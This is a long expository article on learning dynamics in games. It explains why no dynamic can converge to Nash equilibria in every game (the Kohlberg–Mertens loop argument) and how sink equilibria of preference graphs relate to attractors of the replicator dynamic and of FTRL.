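Every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of the replicator dynamic, but so is every pure profile, and pure profiles are often not equilibria. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic stops only at equilibria, because it moves probability towards every action that would earn more than the player's current average, including unused actions. However, it may never stop. *Perturbations of Set-Valued Dynamical Systems, with Applications to Game Theory* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2012) cites an analysis of the step-by-step version, which comes from one of Nash's existence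 proofs. In matching pennies, with small steps, play approaches a closed curve around the equilibrium, with a radius of the same order as the step size.

The third condition excludes such cycles, since every point on a cycle is chain recurrent. If it holds, Conley's theorem supplies a continuous function V that keeps decreasing until play reaches the equilibria. The 2023 paper directly requires a function V that decreases along every trajectory outside the set of equilibria and is constant on each connected piece of that set. It also requires every equilibrium to be a fixed point, since players at an equilibrium have no reason to move.

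### The Kohlberg–Mertens game

The game in the proof comes from a 1986 paper by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. The first player chooses the row, and the first number in each cell is that player's payoff.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Action 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Action 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Suppose the second player uses the three actions with probabilities y₁, y₂ and y₃. The first player's actions then earn:

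- action 1: y₁ − y₃
- action 2: −y₁ − y₃
- action 3: y₁ − 2y₃

Action 1 is always a best reply. Action 2 earns 2y₁ less than action 1, so it is a best reply only if the opponent never plays action 1. Action 3 earns y₃ less than action 1, so it is a best reply only if the opponent never plays action 3. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for the second player.

These conditions are enough to find all the equilibria. Start at (1, 1), where both players choose action 1. While the first player stays there, the second can shift from action 1 to action 3 at no cost, and every mix along the way is an equilibrium. At (1, 3) the second player no longer uses action 1, so the first player can shift from action 1 to action 2 at no cost. Continuing like this, with one player shifting at a time, gives the path

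(1, 1) → (1, 3) → (2, 3) → (2, 2) → (3, 2) → (3, 1) → (1, 1).

The set of equilibria is therefore a closed loop with six straight edges. The loop lies in the strategy space, which is the product of two triangles. This space has four dimensions because each player can choose two probabilities freely.

### Why the loop cannot attract everything

The Conley index of an attractor describes its shape by counting the holes of each dimension in a trapping region around it. In dimension 0 it counts separate pieces, in dimension 1 it counts holes on which a loop of string could catch, and in dimension 2 it counts enclosed cavities, like the inside of a hollow ball. A solid disc has one piece and no holes, while a ring has one piece and one hole.

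The counts don't depend on which trapping region one uses for a given attractor. If two trapping regions have the same attractor, the dynamic carries each into the other in finite time. In continuous time, it slides the points without tearing the region or gluing parts of it together, so both regions must have the same holes. In discrete time, points jump, so the index also has to record what each step does to the holes, but the proof is otherwise similar.

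Now suppose that some dynamic satisfies the 2023 definition in the Kohlberg–Mertens game. A contradiction follows in four steps:

1. V decreases everywhere except on the loop, so all play approaches the loop. The loop is therefore an attractor whose basin is the entire strategy space.
2. The strategy space is then itself a trapping region for the loop. As a product of two triangles, it has one piece and no holes.
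3. The points where V is only slightly above its value on the loop form another trapping region. This one is a thin tube around the loop. A string that runs once round the tube can't shrink to a point inside it, so the tube has a hole.
4. Both trapping regions have the same attractor, so they should have the same number of holes, but they don't. No such dynamic exists.

Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, give a shorter proof that is easier to picture. The strategy space has no holes, so one can stretch a disc across the loop. If every point of the disc then follows the dynamic, the points on its edge stay still because they are equilibria. If the loop attracts everything uniformly, the whole disc must eventually lie inside the thin tube around the loop, with its edge still running round the loop. No such disc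 fits in the tube, just as a soap film on a wire ring can't withdraw to the wire without breaking.

A dynamic can still make the loop attract nearby play, but then some starting points must lie outside the loop's basin of attraction. These points form the dual repeller. The 2022 preprint shows that the dual repeller has the same Conley index as a fixed point that pushes play away in two independent directions. If the dynamic is also reversible (it can be run backwards in time), the dual repeller must contain a fixed point. Players who start at that point stay there, even though at least one of them would gain by deviating.

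This leftover set of starting points may be very small. For example, if play on a disc spirals outwards to the rim, it reaches the rim from every starting point except the exact centre. The theorem doesn't give a minimum size for the leftover set, so it doesn't rule out convergence from almost every starting point.

Benaïm and colleagues had already stated the result in 2012, using the same game. Their argument compares two whole numbers, the fixed-point index and the Euler characteristic, which must be equal if a connected set of equilibria attracts everything nearby. In this game the index is 1 because all the equilibria belong to a single connected set, but the Euler characteristic is 0 because that set is a loop, so the set cannot attract everything nearby. Their version also covers rules that allow several possible directions of motion from the same point, such as the best-response dynamic,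 in which players drift towards any of their current best replies. Milionis and colleagues credit this work as an inspiration but call the argument incomplete, partly because it relies on a preprint that seems never to have been published.

### Trajectories may still end at equilibria

Learners in the Kohlberg–Mertens game can still reach an equilibrium despite the theorem. Under the replicator dynamic, they do so from every starting point at which both players use all three actions.

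The first player chooses actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the second player with probabilities y₁, y₂ and y₃. For the first player, action 1 earns 2y₁ more than action 2 and y₃ more than action 3, so log(x₁/x₂) rises at the rate 2y₁ and log(x₁/x₃) at the rate y₃. The second player's probabilities change in the same way. For both players, the probability of action 1 rises and that of action 2 falls to zero. The probability of action 3 also falls to zero for at least one player, because each player's action 3 keeps becoming less likely relative to action 1 as long as the other player keeps using action 3. Play therefore converges to an equilibrium on one of the two edges that meet at (1, 1).

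What fails is the condition on chain recurrence. Suppose play starts near (2, 2), with both players giving action 1 the same small probability s and action 2 the rest. Then

ds/dt = 2s²(1 − s),

so play leaves the neighbourhood of (2, 2) and approaches (1, 1). At s = 1/2, each player could gain half a point by switching to action 1, so this profile isn't an equilibrium. But small jumps along the loop, where every point is fixed, can take play from (1, 1) back to (2, 2). The profile at s = 1/2 is therefore chain recurrent. For the same reason, no suitable V exists for this dynamic. V would have to decrease on the way from (2, 2) to (1, 1), yet have the same value at both, since they belong to the same connected piece.

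Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, distinguish several meanings of convergence. One requires only that every trajectory converge to some Nash equilibrium, and another also requires that some function V decrease along the way. A simple rule satisfies both requirements in every game. It fixes one equilibrium in advance and, from any other profile, moves play straight towards it at a speed proportional to the total that the players could gain by switching to best replies. Play stops at the first equilibrium on the line, which is the chosen one unless another lies in between. The impossibility theorem applies only if V must also be constant on each connected piece of the equilibrium set.

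That extra requirement matters if one expects disturbances, because they can move play along a connected set of equilibria without resistance, and play may then leave that set from a different point. A forecaster who cares only about undisturbed trajectories has much less reason to impose the requirement.

### Approximate equilibria

A learning rule might instead aim for an approximate equilibrium. In an *ε-equilibrium*, no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Milionis and colleagues computed the ε-equilibria of the Kohlberg–Mertens game with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The set is a thickened version of the loop, and its hole stays open up to ε = 0.09 and closes somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12. An ε of 0.09 corresponds to 0.27 points in the table above, where payoffs range from −2 to 1.

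The earlier proof also works for ε-equilibria, which form a thickened version of the loop, as long as the thickened loop still has a hole. It also works for every game with payoffs close enough to those of the original game. The ε/2-equilibria of such a game include the original loop and lie inside the thickened loop, so they have a hole too. The theorem therefore covers a set of games with positive measure, so someone who drew all 18 payoffs at random would have a positive chance of getting one of these games.

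The approximate theorem looks stronger than the original because it does not depend on one special game, but Milionis and colleagues point out that it also assumes more. It requires every approximate equilibrium to be a fixed point, so players have to stop as soon as none of them could gain more than ε. The straight-line rule does not meet this requirement, because it keeps moving while it is inside the thickened loop. Almost every game near the Kohlberg–Mertens game has only isolated exact equilibria, and in those games the rule reaches an exact equilibrium, which is also an approximate one. The approximate theorem is therefore not much of an obstacle for someone who only wants play to end within 0.09 of equilibrium.

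### Games whose equilibria are isolated

The Kohlberg–Mertens game is *degenerate*, meaning it has exact payoff ties that almost any small change to the payoffs would break. In a nondegenerate two-player game, a mix of k actions never has more than k pure best replies, but in this game actions 1 and 3 are both best replies to the single action 1. Nondegenerate games have a finite, odd number of equilibria, so their equilibrium sets consist of isolated points and have no holes.

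Milionis and colleagues show that, in every nondegenerate game, the straight-line rule satisfies their definition and its chain recurrent points are exactly the Nash equilibria. The rule moves all play toward one chosen point, so small jumps can't return play to where it started. The impossibility theorem therefore does not extend to typical games under the same definition.

The straight-line rule is a poor model of learning, though, because it requires somebody to compute an equilibrium before the players have learned anything. It can also push players away from good equilibria. In the earlier coordination game, a rule that heads for (1, 0) would make play leave the strict equilibrium (0, 1) after any small disturbance.

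More natural rules can fail even when the equilibria are isolated. Benaïm and colleagues describe three drivers who each choose one of two roads and each lose a point if all three choose the same one. In one equilibrium, every driver chooses between the roads at random with equal probability. The other equilibria form a loop, on which two drivers take different roads and the third may take either. Under the best-response dynamic, the loop attracts nearby play. If one driver gets a small bonus at each of the loop's six corners, the bonuses can be arranged so that at every corner exactly one driver gains by switching, and the switch leads to the next corner. The only remaining equilibrium is then near the even mix, where play is unstable. An attractor remains close to the old loop, but it contains no equilibria.

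The straight-line rule needs to be given an equilibrium in advance, and Milionis and colleagues conjectured that this difficulty is unavoidable. They proposed that computing the direction and speed of a convergent dynamic from a nondegenerate game's payoffs is as hard as computing an equilibrium. No known algorithm computes an equilibrium quickly in all games. The conjecture is difficult to prove because a rule might take an enormous number of steps, each easy to compute.

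Biggar and colleagues restated the conjecture in 2026 and left it open, but they settled the case of the straight-line rule. The rule's direction at a single point gives a line that must contain an equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy. They also proved that a convergent rule and its function V cannot both be easy to compute unless two complexity classes are equal, and most researchers believe they are not. They found that the usual style of hardness proof is unlikely to work for the general conjecture, because knowing only a rule's next step at a manageable number of points may reveal nothing about where the equilibria are.

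### Limited information, memory and chance

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved a different impossibility result in 2003, about *uncoupled* learning rules, in which a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoff functions. The replicator dynamic is uncoupled, since each player responds only to what its own actions would earn. Hart and Mas-Colell constructed a game with a single, mixed equilibrium that no uncoupled rule reaches, as Toonsi and Shamma recount in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2026). An isolated equilibrium presents no topological obstacle, so convergence fails here because the players lack information. The straight-line rule does not contradict this result, because computing the equilibrium requires everyone's payoffs.

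Toonsi and Shamma explain that this result also assumes that a learner's only changing variable is its current mix. *Higher-order* rules let it keep others as well, such as an estimate of where payoffs are heading. Matching pennies shows why this can help. Near the centre, write u = x − 1/2 and v = y − 1/2. The replicator dynamic is then approximately du/dt = v and dv/dt = −u, so play circles the centre. If each player instead responds to a forecast of the other's mix a short time γ ahead, the equations become

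du/dt = (v − γu)/(1 + γ²),

dv/dt = −(u + γv)/(1 + γ²).

The terms with γ move play towards the equilibrium. With γ = 0.1, each lap cuts the distance to the equilibrium by almost half. In practice, a player would have to estimate the other's movement from past payoffs, which requires memory.

Earlier work had used an anticipatory rule of this kind to reach the equilibrium in Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample. Toonsi and Shamma prove more generally that if a mixed equilibrium uses every action and satisfies a regularity condition, which almost all games meet, some uncoupled higher-order rule converges to it from nearby starting points. But the rule may have to suit the particular game, because they also construct pairs of games where any rule stable at the fully mixed equilibrium of one is unstable at that of the other. Some mixed equilibria also require rules whose extra variables are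 themselves unstable. This is worrying because Toonsi and Shamma link the stability of these variables to whether a player whose payoffs stay constant ends up playing a best reply, which is a basic test of sensible learning.

Other researchers have designed rules specifically for zero-sum games. An *extragradient* method takes a trial step, then returns to the starting point and uses the payoffs from the trial to take the real step. An *optimistic* method skips the trial step and uses the last two rounds of play to anticipate the next. Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that both kinds converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, where multiplicative weights drifts away from it. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because the equilibria of a finite two-player zero-sum game form a convex set, which has no hole.

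Holes can appear in zero-sum games with a continuous range of actions. Soleymani and colleagues study one in which each player picks a point in a cube. If the first player picks x and the second picks y, the first player earns

φ(x) + ½|x − y|², where φ(x) = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₂,

and the second player loses the same amount. The second player therefore wants to copy the first. The paper looks at *first-order equilibria*, where the payoff slopes give neither player a reason to make a small move. Along the edge (t, 0, 0) of the cube, the slopes of φ in the three directions are 0, t − 1 and −t. Sliding along the edge makes no difference to φ, and moving off it into the cube cannot raise φ to first order. Six such edges form a loop, and the only other first-order equilibrium is at the centre of the cube, with both players choosing the same point in every case.

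Soleymani and colleagues prove that no continuous deterministic rule can keep all these equilibria fixed and also make play converge uniformly to the whole set from every starting point. Adding a finite memory doesn't help if the memory variables have the same resting values at every equilibrium and their range has no holes. The result covers extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods under those conditions. It does not cover rules that move toward one selected equilibrium, change direction discontinuously, or use randomness.

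Random rules avoid the obstacle because they do not map a disc of starting points continuously. Milionis and colleagues give the crude example of players who jump to a completely random profile at every step. The players eventually land arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long, and the next jump takes them away again. The preprint cites a better rule, which Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2006. Under this random, uncoupled rule, play converges to approximate equilibria with probability one.

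### What the theorem leaves open about chain recurrence

The impossibility theorem shows that the chain recurrent set can contain more than the Nash equilibria whatever rule the players follow. It does not show that the set is a better forecast, which Papadimitriou and Piliouras had proposed in 2018 on other grounds. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, the set is a worse forecast of undisturbed replicator play. Players who start with all their actions in use end up at an equilibrium on one of two edges, but the lowest chain component contains all six edges, as well as the profiles between (2, 2) and (1, 1) at which both players could do better.

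Small random disturbances may not improve the forecast much. To get back from (1, 1) to (2, 2), play must follow three edges of the loop. On the first, the second player shifts from action 1 to action 3. But if a disturbance makes the first player use action 3 even slightly, the second player's action 3 becomes worse than action 1, and play moves back towards (1, 1). The definition of chain recurrence allows jumps that stay exactly on the loop, but random disturbances would rarely keep play there.

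The chain recurrent set of this game also varies with the learning rule. Benaïm and colleagues point out that for some rules the set is a disc whose edge is the loop of equilibria.

A positive case for chain components or attractors would need evidence that learners end up in them and a practical way to find them. Milionis and colleagues cite a study by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer in which cycles of best replies predicted when six learning rules would fail to converge. An analyst can find such cycles from the payoff table without simulating any learners.

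## Finding attractors from the graph of profitable deviations

A payoff table shows which changes of action would benefit each player. Drawing these changes as arrows between pure profiles gives a graph. Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed using the graph's sink components, which no arrow leaves, as a computable substitute for the lowest chain components. Biggar and Shames made this proposal precise in two conjectures. Both are false, but the graph still gives the attractors exactly in several large classes of games. In many others, the graph alone isn't enough, but the sizes of the payoffs determine the attractors.

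### Drawing the graph

The *preference graph* of a game has a node for every pure profile. If two profiles differ in only one player's action, an arrow points to the one that player prefers, or arrows run both ways if the player is indifferent. A set of profiles is *closed under better replies* if no arrow leaves it. A *sink equilibrium* is a closed set whose profiles can all reach one another along arrows, so it contains no smaller closed set. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced sink equilibria in 2005.

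As an example, suppose both players in matching pennies have a third action, "pass". If both pass, each earns 1. If only one passes, that player loses 2 and the other gets 0. The matcher chooses the row, and the matcher's payoff is listed first.

| | Heads | Tails | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, −2 |
| **Pass** | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

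The matcher's arrows come from comparing the first numbers within each column, and the opponent's come from comparing the second numbers within each row. If the opponent plays heads, the matcher prefers heads to tails and tails to passing. If the opponent passes, the matcher likes passing best and is indifferent between heads and tails, so arrows run both ways between (heads, pass) and (tails, pass).

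The four profiles in which nobody passes form a loop:

(heads, heads) → (heads, tails) → (tails, tails) → (tails, heads) → (heads, heads).

No arrow leaves this loop, because a player who passes alone gets −2, the worst payoff in the table. No arrow leaves (pass, pass) either, because a player who stops passing gets 0 instead of 1. From each of the other four profiles, where exactly one player passes, arrows lead both to the loop and to (pass, pass). The game therefore has two sink equilibria, the four-profile loop and the single profile (pass, pass).

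Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, and standard graph algorithms find them all in time almost proportional to the size of the payoff table. If players took turns making profitable changes at random, they would eventually enter a sink equilibrium and stay there. But learners who adjust probabilities all at once don't move along arrows one at a time, so it isn't obvious that the graph helps much in predicting their behavior.

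### Why every attractor contains a sink equilibrium

Biggar and Shames proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium. The volume argument described earlier shows that every attractor contains a pure profile. The rest of the proof concerns the edges of the strategy space.

Suppose an attractor contains the pure profile p, and an arrow leads from p to q. Only one player mixes on the edge between p and q. If that player strictly prefers q, the replicator dynamic moves them towards it. Points on the edge close to p lie in the attractor's basin and converge to q, so q belongs to the attractor. If the player is indifferent, every point on the edge is fixed. A fixed point in the basin must already belong to the attractor, so the attractor extends along the whole edge and includes q. By repeating this step, we can follow the arrows from p to a sink equilibrium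 without leaving the attractor.

Two different minimal attractors cannot overlap, so a game has at most as many minimal attractors as sink equilibria, and therefore only finitely many.

Biggar and Shames also showed that the chain component around a sink equilibrium contains its entire span, the mixed profiles that put probability only on profiles in the sink equilibrium. The proof starts with the edges of the strategy space and proceeds to larger faces. If an attractor contained the boundary of a face but not all of its interior, the dual repeller within that face would lie entirely in the interior, which the volume argument rules out when applied backwards in time. So if every pure profile can be reached from every other by following arrows, the whole strategy space is a single chain component. This applies to any two-by-two game whose arrows form a loop, as in matching pennies, and almost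 none of these games are zero-sum.

Abbadi and colleagues extended these results to follow-the-regularized-leader rules with *steep* penalties, such as entropy, which keep every probability above zero. The argument about edges fails for other penalties because an unused action can come back into use. For those penalties, they proved that no strictly profitable change leads out of the pure profiles in a stable set. If one did, they could start the other players with running totals so lopsided that their play would hardly change for a long time. Meanwhile, the deviating player's total for the better action would overtake the rest, and play would leave the set.

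In two-player zero-sum games, sink equilibria and minimal attractors correspond exactly. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (Biggar and Shames, 2023) proves that such a game has one sink equilibrium, and that its span is the only minimal attractor and draws in all play that starts with every action in use. The paper gives a three-by-three example whose sink equilibrium contains every profile except (a, a). Raising the first player's payoff at (a, c) from 3 to 4 changes the actions that player uses at the Nash equilibrium from b and c to a and c. No arrow changes direction, so the attractor stays the same. An analyst with only rough payoff estimates could therefore get the attractor right and the equilibrium wrong.

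### Two conjectures and a local source

Biggar and Shames made two conjectures. The weaker was that each minimal attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and each sink equilibrium lies in exactly one minimal attractor. The stronger was that the minimal attractors are exactly the spans of the sink equilibria. If the stronger conjecture had been true, the long-run outcome of replicator learning would have depended only on how players rank their options. It held in every case anyone had worked out, including potential games and all two-player games without ties in which one player has only two actions.

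Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) refuted both conjectures in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*. The simplest kind of failure needs only three actions per player. In the symmetric game below, each cell gives a player's payoff for that player's action and the other's.

| Own action | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
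| **C** | 1 | −3 | −1 |

No arrow enters (A, A) or (C, C). The other seven profiles form the only sink equilibrium, because arrows lead round two loops that meet at (B, B):

(B, B) → (A, B) → (A, C) → (B, C) → (B, B),

(B, B) → (B, A) → (C, A) → (C, B) → (B, B).

Now suppose both players start near (B, B), never use C, and put the same small probability w on A. They are then playing the coordination game from earlier, in which players lose a point for choosing the same action, and

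dw/dt = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w).

So w rises to 1/2, where the players play (A, A) a quarter of the time. This mixed profile is outside the span of the sink equilibrium, because (A, A) is not in the sink equilibrium. But any attractor containing (B, B) must also contain any profile that play starting near (B, B) converges to. The span is therefore not an attractor, and the stronger conjecture fails.

Biggar and Papadimitriou call a point like (B, B) a *local source*. To test whether a mixed profile x in the span of a sink equilibrium is one, look for a smaller game, made by keeping only some of each player's actions, such that:

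- x is a mixed profile of the smaller game;
- the smaller game includes at least one pure profile outside the sink equilibrium;
- within the smaller game, the actions a player uses at x all earn the same, and every unused action would earn strictly more.

Near x, each action in the smaller game that is unused at x grows exponentially, at a rate equal to its payoff advantage. Some trajectory therefore leaves x with all the smaller game's actions in use, which takes it outside the span. So the span of a sink equilibrium with a local source is never an attractor.

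### A leak between two sink equilibria

The example above doesn't refute the weaker conjecture, since that example has one sink equilibrium and one minimal attractor. To refute the conjecture, Biggar and Papadimitriou needed a game in which play can move from one sink equilibrium to another.

Their first construction has three players. It is built around a smaller game in which each player chooses 0 or 1, and everybody earns 1 if an odd number of players choose 1 and nothing otherwise. Every arrow in this smaller game leads from a profile with an even number of 1s to a profile with an odd number. The arrows from (0, 0, 0) lead to the three profiles with a single 1, which have no outgoing arrows, so no path leads from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The full game gives two of the players a third action, and its other profiles are arranged so that (0, 0, 0) belongs to one sink equilibrium and (1, 1,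 1) to another.

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the players' probabilities of choosing 1. Under the replicator dynamic,

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁)(1 − 2x₂)(1 − 2x₃),

and the other two equations have the same form. If all three probabilities start at the same value w, they stay equal, and

dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

This rate is never negative, and it is zero only at 0, 1/2 and 1. Play that starts just above 0 rises to 1/2, so an attractor containing (0, 0, 0) must also contain the midpoint. Play that starts just above 1/2 rises to 1, so the attractor must also contain (1, 1, 1) and the rest of the sink equilibrium that includes it. The game therefore has two sink equilibria but only one minimal attractor.

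This refutes the conjecture, but play escapes the original sink equilibrium only under narrow conditions. The ratio of x₁(1 − x₁) to x₂(1 − x₂) never changes, and likewise for the other pairs. So if all three probabilities start small and one is larger than the others, it reaches 1/2 first. The other two then fall back to zero, and play ends at a profile with a single 1, inside the original sink equilibrium. Play that starts near (0, 0, 0) reaches the midpoint only if all three players begin with exactly the same probability. Even then it needs a push to go further, and by symmetry a push in a random direction leads to (1, 1, 1) only a quarter of the time. Escape is also slow, since play on the diagonal takes about 100 time units to get from w = 0.51 to w = 0.9.

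The same trick can't work with two players. If a two-player game contains a profile with no arrows in (a source) and another with no arrows out (a sink), and they differ in both players' actions, a path always leads from the source to the sink. One player switches to their action in the sink, which is profitable because every arrow at the source leads out. Then the other player does the same, which is profitable because every arrow at the sink leads in.

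Biggar and Papadimitriou built a longer route out of two-by-three games. Each game has two mixed rest points, and each rest point uses only two of the column player's three actions. At one of them, the row player's mix makes the column player indifferent between columns 1 and 2. The arrows don't determine whether column 3 would earn more there, because that depends on the sizes of the payoffs. If column 3 does earn more, a trajectory leads from this rest point to the other one. With different payoffs and the same arrows, the trajectory runs the other way. By overlapping such games and choosing suitable payoffs, they led play from a profile in one sink equilibrium through three mixed rest points and into a second sink equilibrium, although no path of arrows connects the two.

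### Where the arrows are enough

Local sources cannot occur when a sink equilibrium is a *product set*, which consists of all combinations of actions from a chosen subset for each player. Abbadi and colleagues proved that, in a game without ties, a product set is closed under better replies if and only if its span is *asymptotically stable* under FTRL, meaning that play starting close to the span stays close and converges to it.

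Both sink equilibria of matching pennies with passing are product sets, so the theorem applies, and the stability is easy to check by hand. Suppose the opponent passes with probability e. The matcher then earns −2 + 3e by passing, and at least −1 + e from either heads or tails. Passing is worse by at least 1 − 2e, so its probability falls whenever e is below 1/2. The same is true for the opponent, so if both players pass less than 40% of the time, they will pass less and less, and end up playing ordinary matching pennies. The general proof relies on the same kind of gap, because near the span of a closed product set, every outside action earns less than every inside action by some fixed margin.

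Klaus Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 1995 that closed product sets attract nearby play under the replicator dynamic. Boone and Mertikopoulos extended this result to step-by-step FTRL in 2023, but Abbadi and colleagues report that the proof does not cover every nearby starting point, because the quantity it tracks is not always small when play is close to the set. A 2025 paper by Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos avoids this problem for steep penalties, in a version of FTRL with continuous time and random noise. The 2026 proof covers both steep and non-steep penalties, in continuous time without noise.

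In *weakly acyclic* games, which include potential games, arrows lead from every pure profile to a pure Nash equilibrium. The theorem also implies that if a weakly acyclic game has no ties, its minimal attractors under the replicator dynamic are exactly its strict equilibria.

### Where payoff sizes matter

Sink equilibria that are not product sets can be unstable even when no pure profile is a local source. Abbadi and colleagues constructed an example with three players who each have two actions, so the strategy space is a cube. The first player chooses front or back, the second left or right, and the third top or bottom. The only sink equilibrium contains every corner except (back, left, bottom), and its span consists of the three faces that don't touch that corner.

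On the top face, the first two players are effectively playing matching pennies. If p is the probability of front and q the probability of right, the third player earns 1 − p from top and 10p(1 − q) from bottom. Switching from top to bottom gains the third player 10 points at (front, left), loses 1 at (back, left) and (back, right), and makes no difference at (front, right). In the middle of the face, where p = q = 1/2, top earns 0.5 and bottom earns 2.5, so the third player shifts toward bottom. The other two stay close to even mixes during this shift, so all eight corners have positive probability and play has left the span.

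If the 10 were a 1, every arrow would still point the same way, but bottom would earn only 0.25 in the middle of the face and the third player would move back up. The preference graph shows that the third player gains at one corner and loses at two others, but not whether the gain outweighs the losses, which is what matters when the opponents mix.

This instability occurs under every FTRL rule the paper considers, and from starting points where all actions are in use. Because of it, the minimal attractor in this game is larger than the three faces. The attractor still excludes the eighth corner, so it isn't the span of any set of pure profiles and can't be described by listing them.

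The middle of the top face is a local source, though a mixed one. Biggar and Papadimitriou left open whether a sink equilibrium must have a local source when its span is not an attractor, and the question was still unresolved in August 2026. Abbadi and colleagues' example shows that looking for pure local sources isn't enough, but it is consistent with the answer being yes. If so, every such failure would be caused by a local source, though mixed ones can be hard to find.

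Even when the graph determines the attractors, it may leave out most of what an observer wants to know. Abbadi and colleagues simulated four games that have the same preference graph and whose payoff tables differ in a single entry. In all four, the only attractor is the entire strategy space, but play converges to different faces of that space, and its motion becomes more complicated from one game to the next.

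### Two tests that use the payoffs

An analyst who has the payoffs as well as the arrows can often prove that a sink equilibrium is stable. The available tests come from a simple fact about the replicator dynamic. The probability x_α of a pure profile α is the product of the players' probabilities for their parts of it, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

dx_α/dt = x_α · Φ(x, α), where Φ(x, α) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(αᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)].

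Here uᵢ(αᵢ, x₋ᵢ) is player i's payoff if it switched to its action in α while the others stayed at x. So Φ is the sum of what each player would gain by switching alone.

Now let H be a set of pure profiles, and let W be the total probability of all profiles outside it. W is zero exactly on the span of H. Adding up the growth rates gives

dW/dt = Σ x_α x_β Φ(β, α) + terms of order W²,

where the sum runs over every α outside H and every β inside it. If the sum is sufficiently negative near the span, W shrinks and play converges to the span.

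Abbadi and colleagues call H *resilient to aggregate deviations* if

Φ(β, α) ≤ 0 for every β in H and every α outside H.

If H is also closed under better replies, its span is an attractor of the replicator dynamic for any number of players. If all the inequalities are strict, the same is true for a broad class of FTRL rules with steep penalties. The cube game fails the test because Φ is 9 from β = (front, left, top) to α = (back, left, bottom), since the first player would lose 1 and the third would gain 10.

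Checking whether a given set is resilient takes time proportional to the product of the number of players, the number of profiles in the set, and the number outside it. To find resilient sets from scratch, one can draw a second graph with an arrow from β to α whenever Φ(β, α) is positive, and look for sets that no arrow leaves. This takes time proportional to the number of players times the square of the number of pure profiles.

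With two players, many of the terms in dW/dt cancel, and a less demanding test is enough. Biggar and Papadimitriou define a *cavity* as a two-by-two subgame with exactly three of its four profiles in the sink equilibrium. Let (s′, t′) be the missing profile and (s, t) the one diagonally opposite. The cavity is *pseudoconvex* if

[u₁(s′, t) − u₁(s, t)] + [u₂(s, t′) − u₂(s, t)] ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is Φ from (s, t) to the missing profile, so this is the same inequality as before, required only at cavities. It always holds if neither player gains by leaving (s, t), and always fails if both do, because (s, t) is then a local source. If only one player gains by leaving, that gain must not exceed the other player's loss. In the three-action game above, both players gain 1 by leaving (B, B) for A, so the sum is 2 and the inequality fails.

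If every cavity of a sink equilibrium in a two-player game is pseudoconvex, the equilibrium's span is an attractor of the replicator dynamic. Checking the two-by-two subgames is enough to rule out mixed local sources in subgames of any size. The check takes polynomial time. A game with ten actions per player has 2,025 two-by-two subgames, which a computer can check almost instantly. The condition holds for every two-player zero-sum game, for every sink equilibrium that is a product set (since it has no cavities), and for some cycles that belong to neither class.

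Both tests can miss stable sets. Abbadi and colleagues give a game in which all combinations of A and B form a closed set. If play moved from (A, A) to (C, B), which is outside the set, one player would lose 3 and the other would gain 5, so Φ is 2 and the set is not resilient. It is still an attractor because it is a closed product set. A sink equilibrium that fails the pseudoconvexity test but has no obvious local source is harder to deal with, and the theorem's proof does not indicate where play might escape.

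### Attractors larger than the play they predict

A correctly identified attractor can still be a poor forecast. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a two-by-three game in which play converges to a two-by-two subgame whenever every action has positive probability at the start, yet the only attractor is the whole strategy space. Matching pennies becomes a game like this if one player gets a third action that is identical to tails except that it lowers that player's payoff by half a point.

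| | Heads | Tails | Tails with fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 0.5 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1.5 |

Free tails always earns half a point more than paid tails, so the ratio of paid to free tails falls to zero like e^(−t/2). But the graph still has an arrow from (heads, heads) to (heads, tails with fee), because paid tails earns more than heads when the matcher plays heads. Following arrows leads from any of the six profiles to any other, so the whole strategy space is one chain component and no smaller set is an attractor.

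The smaller set isn't an attractor because convergence to it isn't uniform. Suppose the matcher is almost certain to show heads, and the opponent plays paid tails with probability one in a million and free tails with probability one in a trillion. Play then starts extremely close to ordinary matching pennies. Against heads, paid tails gains on the opponent's heads at a rate of 1.5, so it becomes common after about 9 time units. By then free tails has gained on paid tails only by a factor of 100 and is still rare. Play therefore moves far away from ordinary matching pennies before it returns for good. Some starting points arbitrarily close to the smaller set lead to a detour like this.

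This game is a counterexample to a claim Biggar and Shames had made in passing, that a lowest chain component never contains an action that another action always beats. The problem also arises in zero-sum games, where play from the interior converges to the actions used at equilibrium, and the attractor can contain far more actions than these. Biggar and Shames defend the larger forecast with an argument that Papadimitriou and Piliouras made for chain recurrence, that a computer's tiny rounding errors can carry play throughout the attractor.

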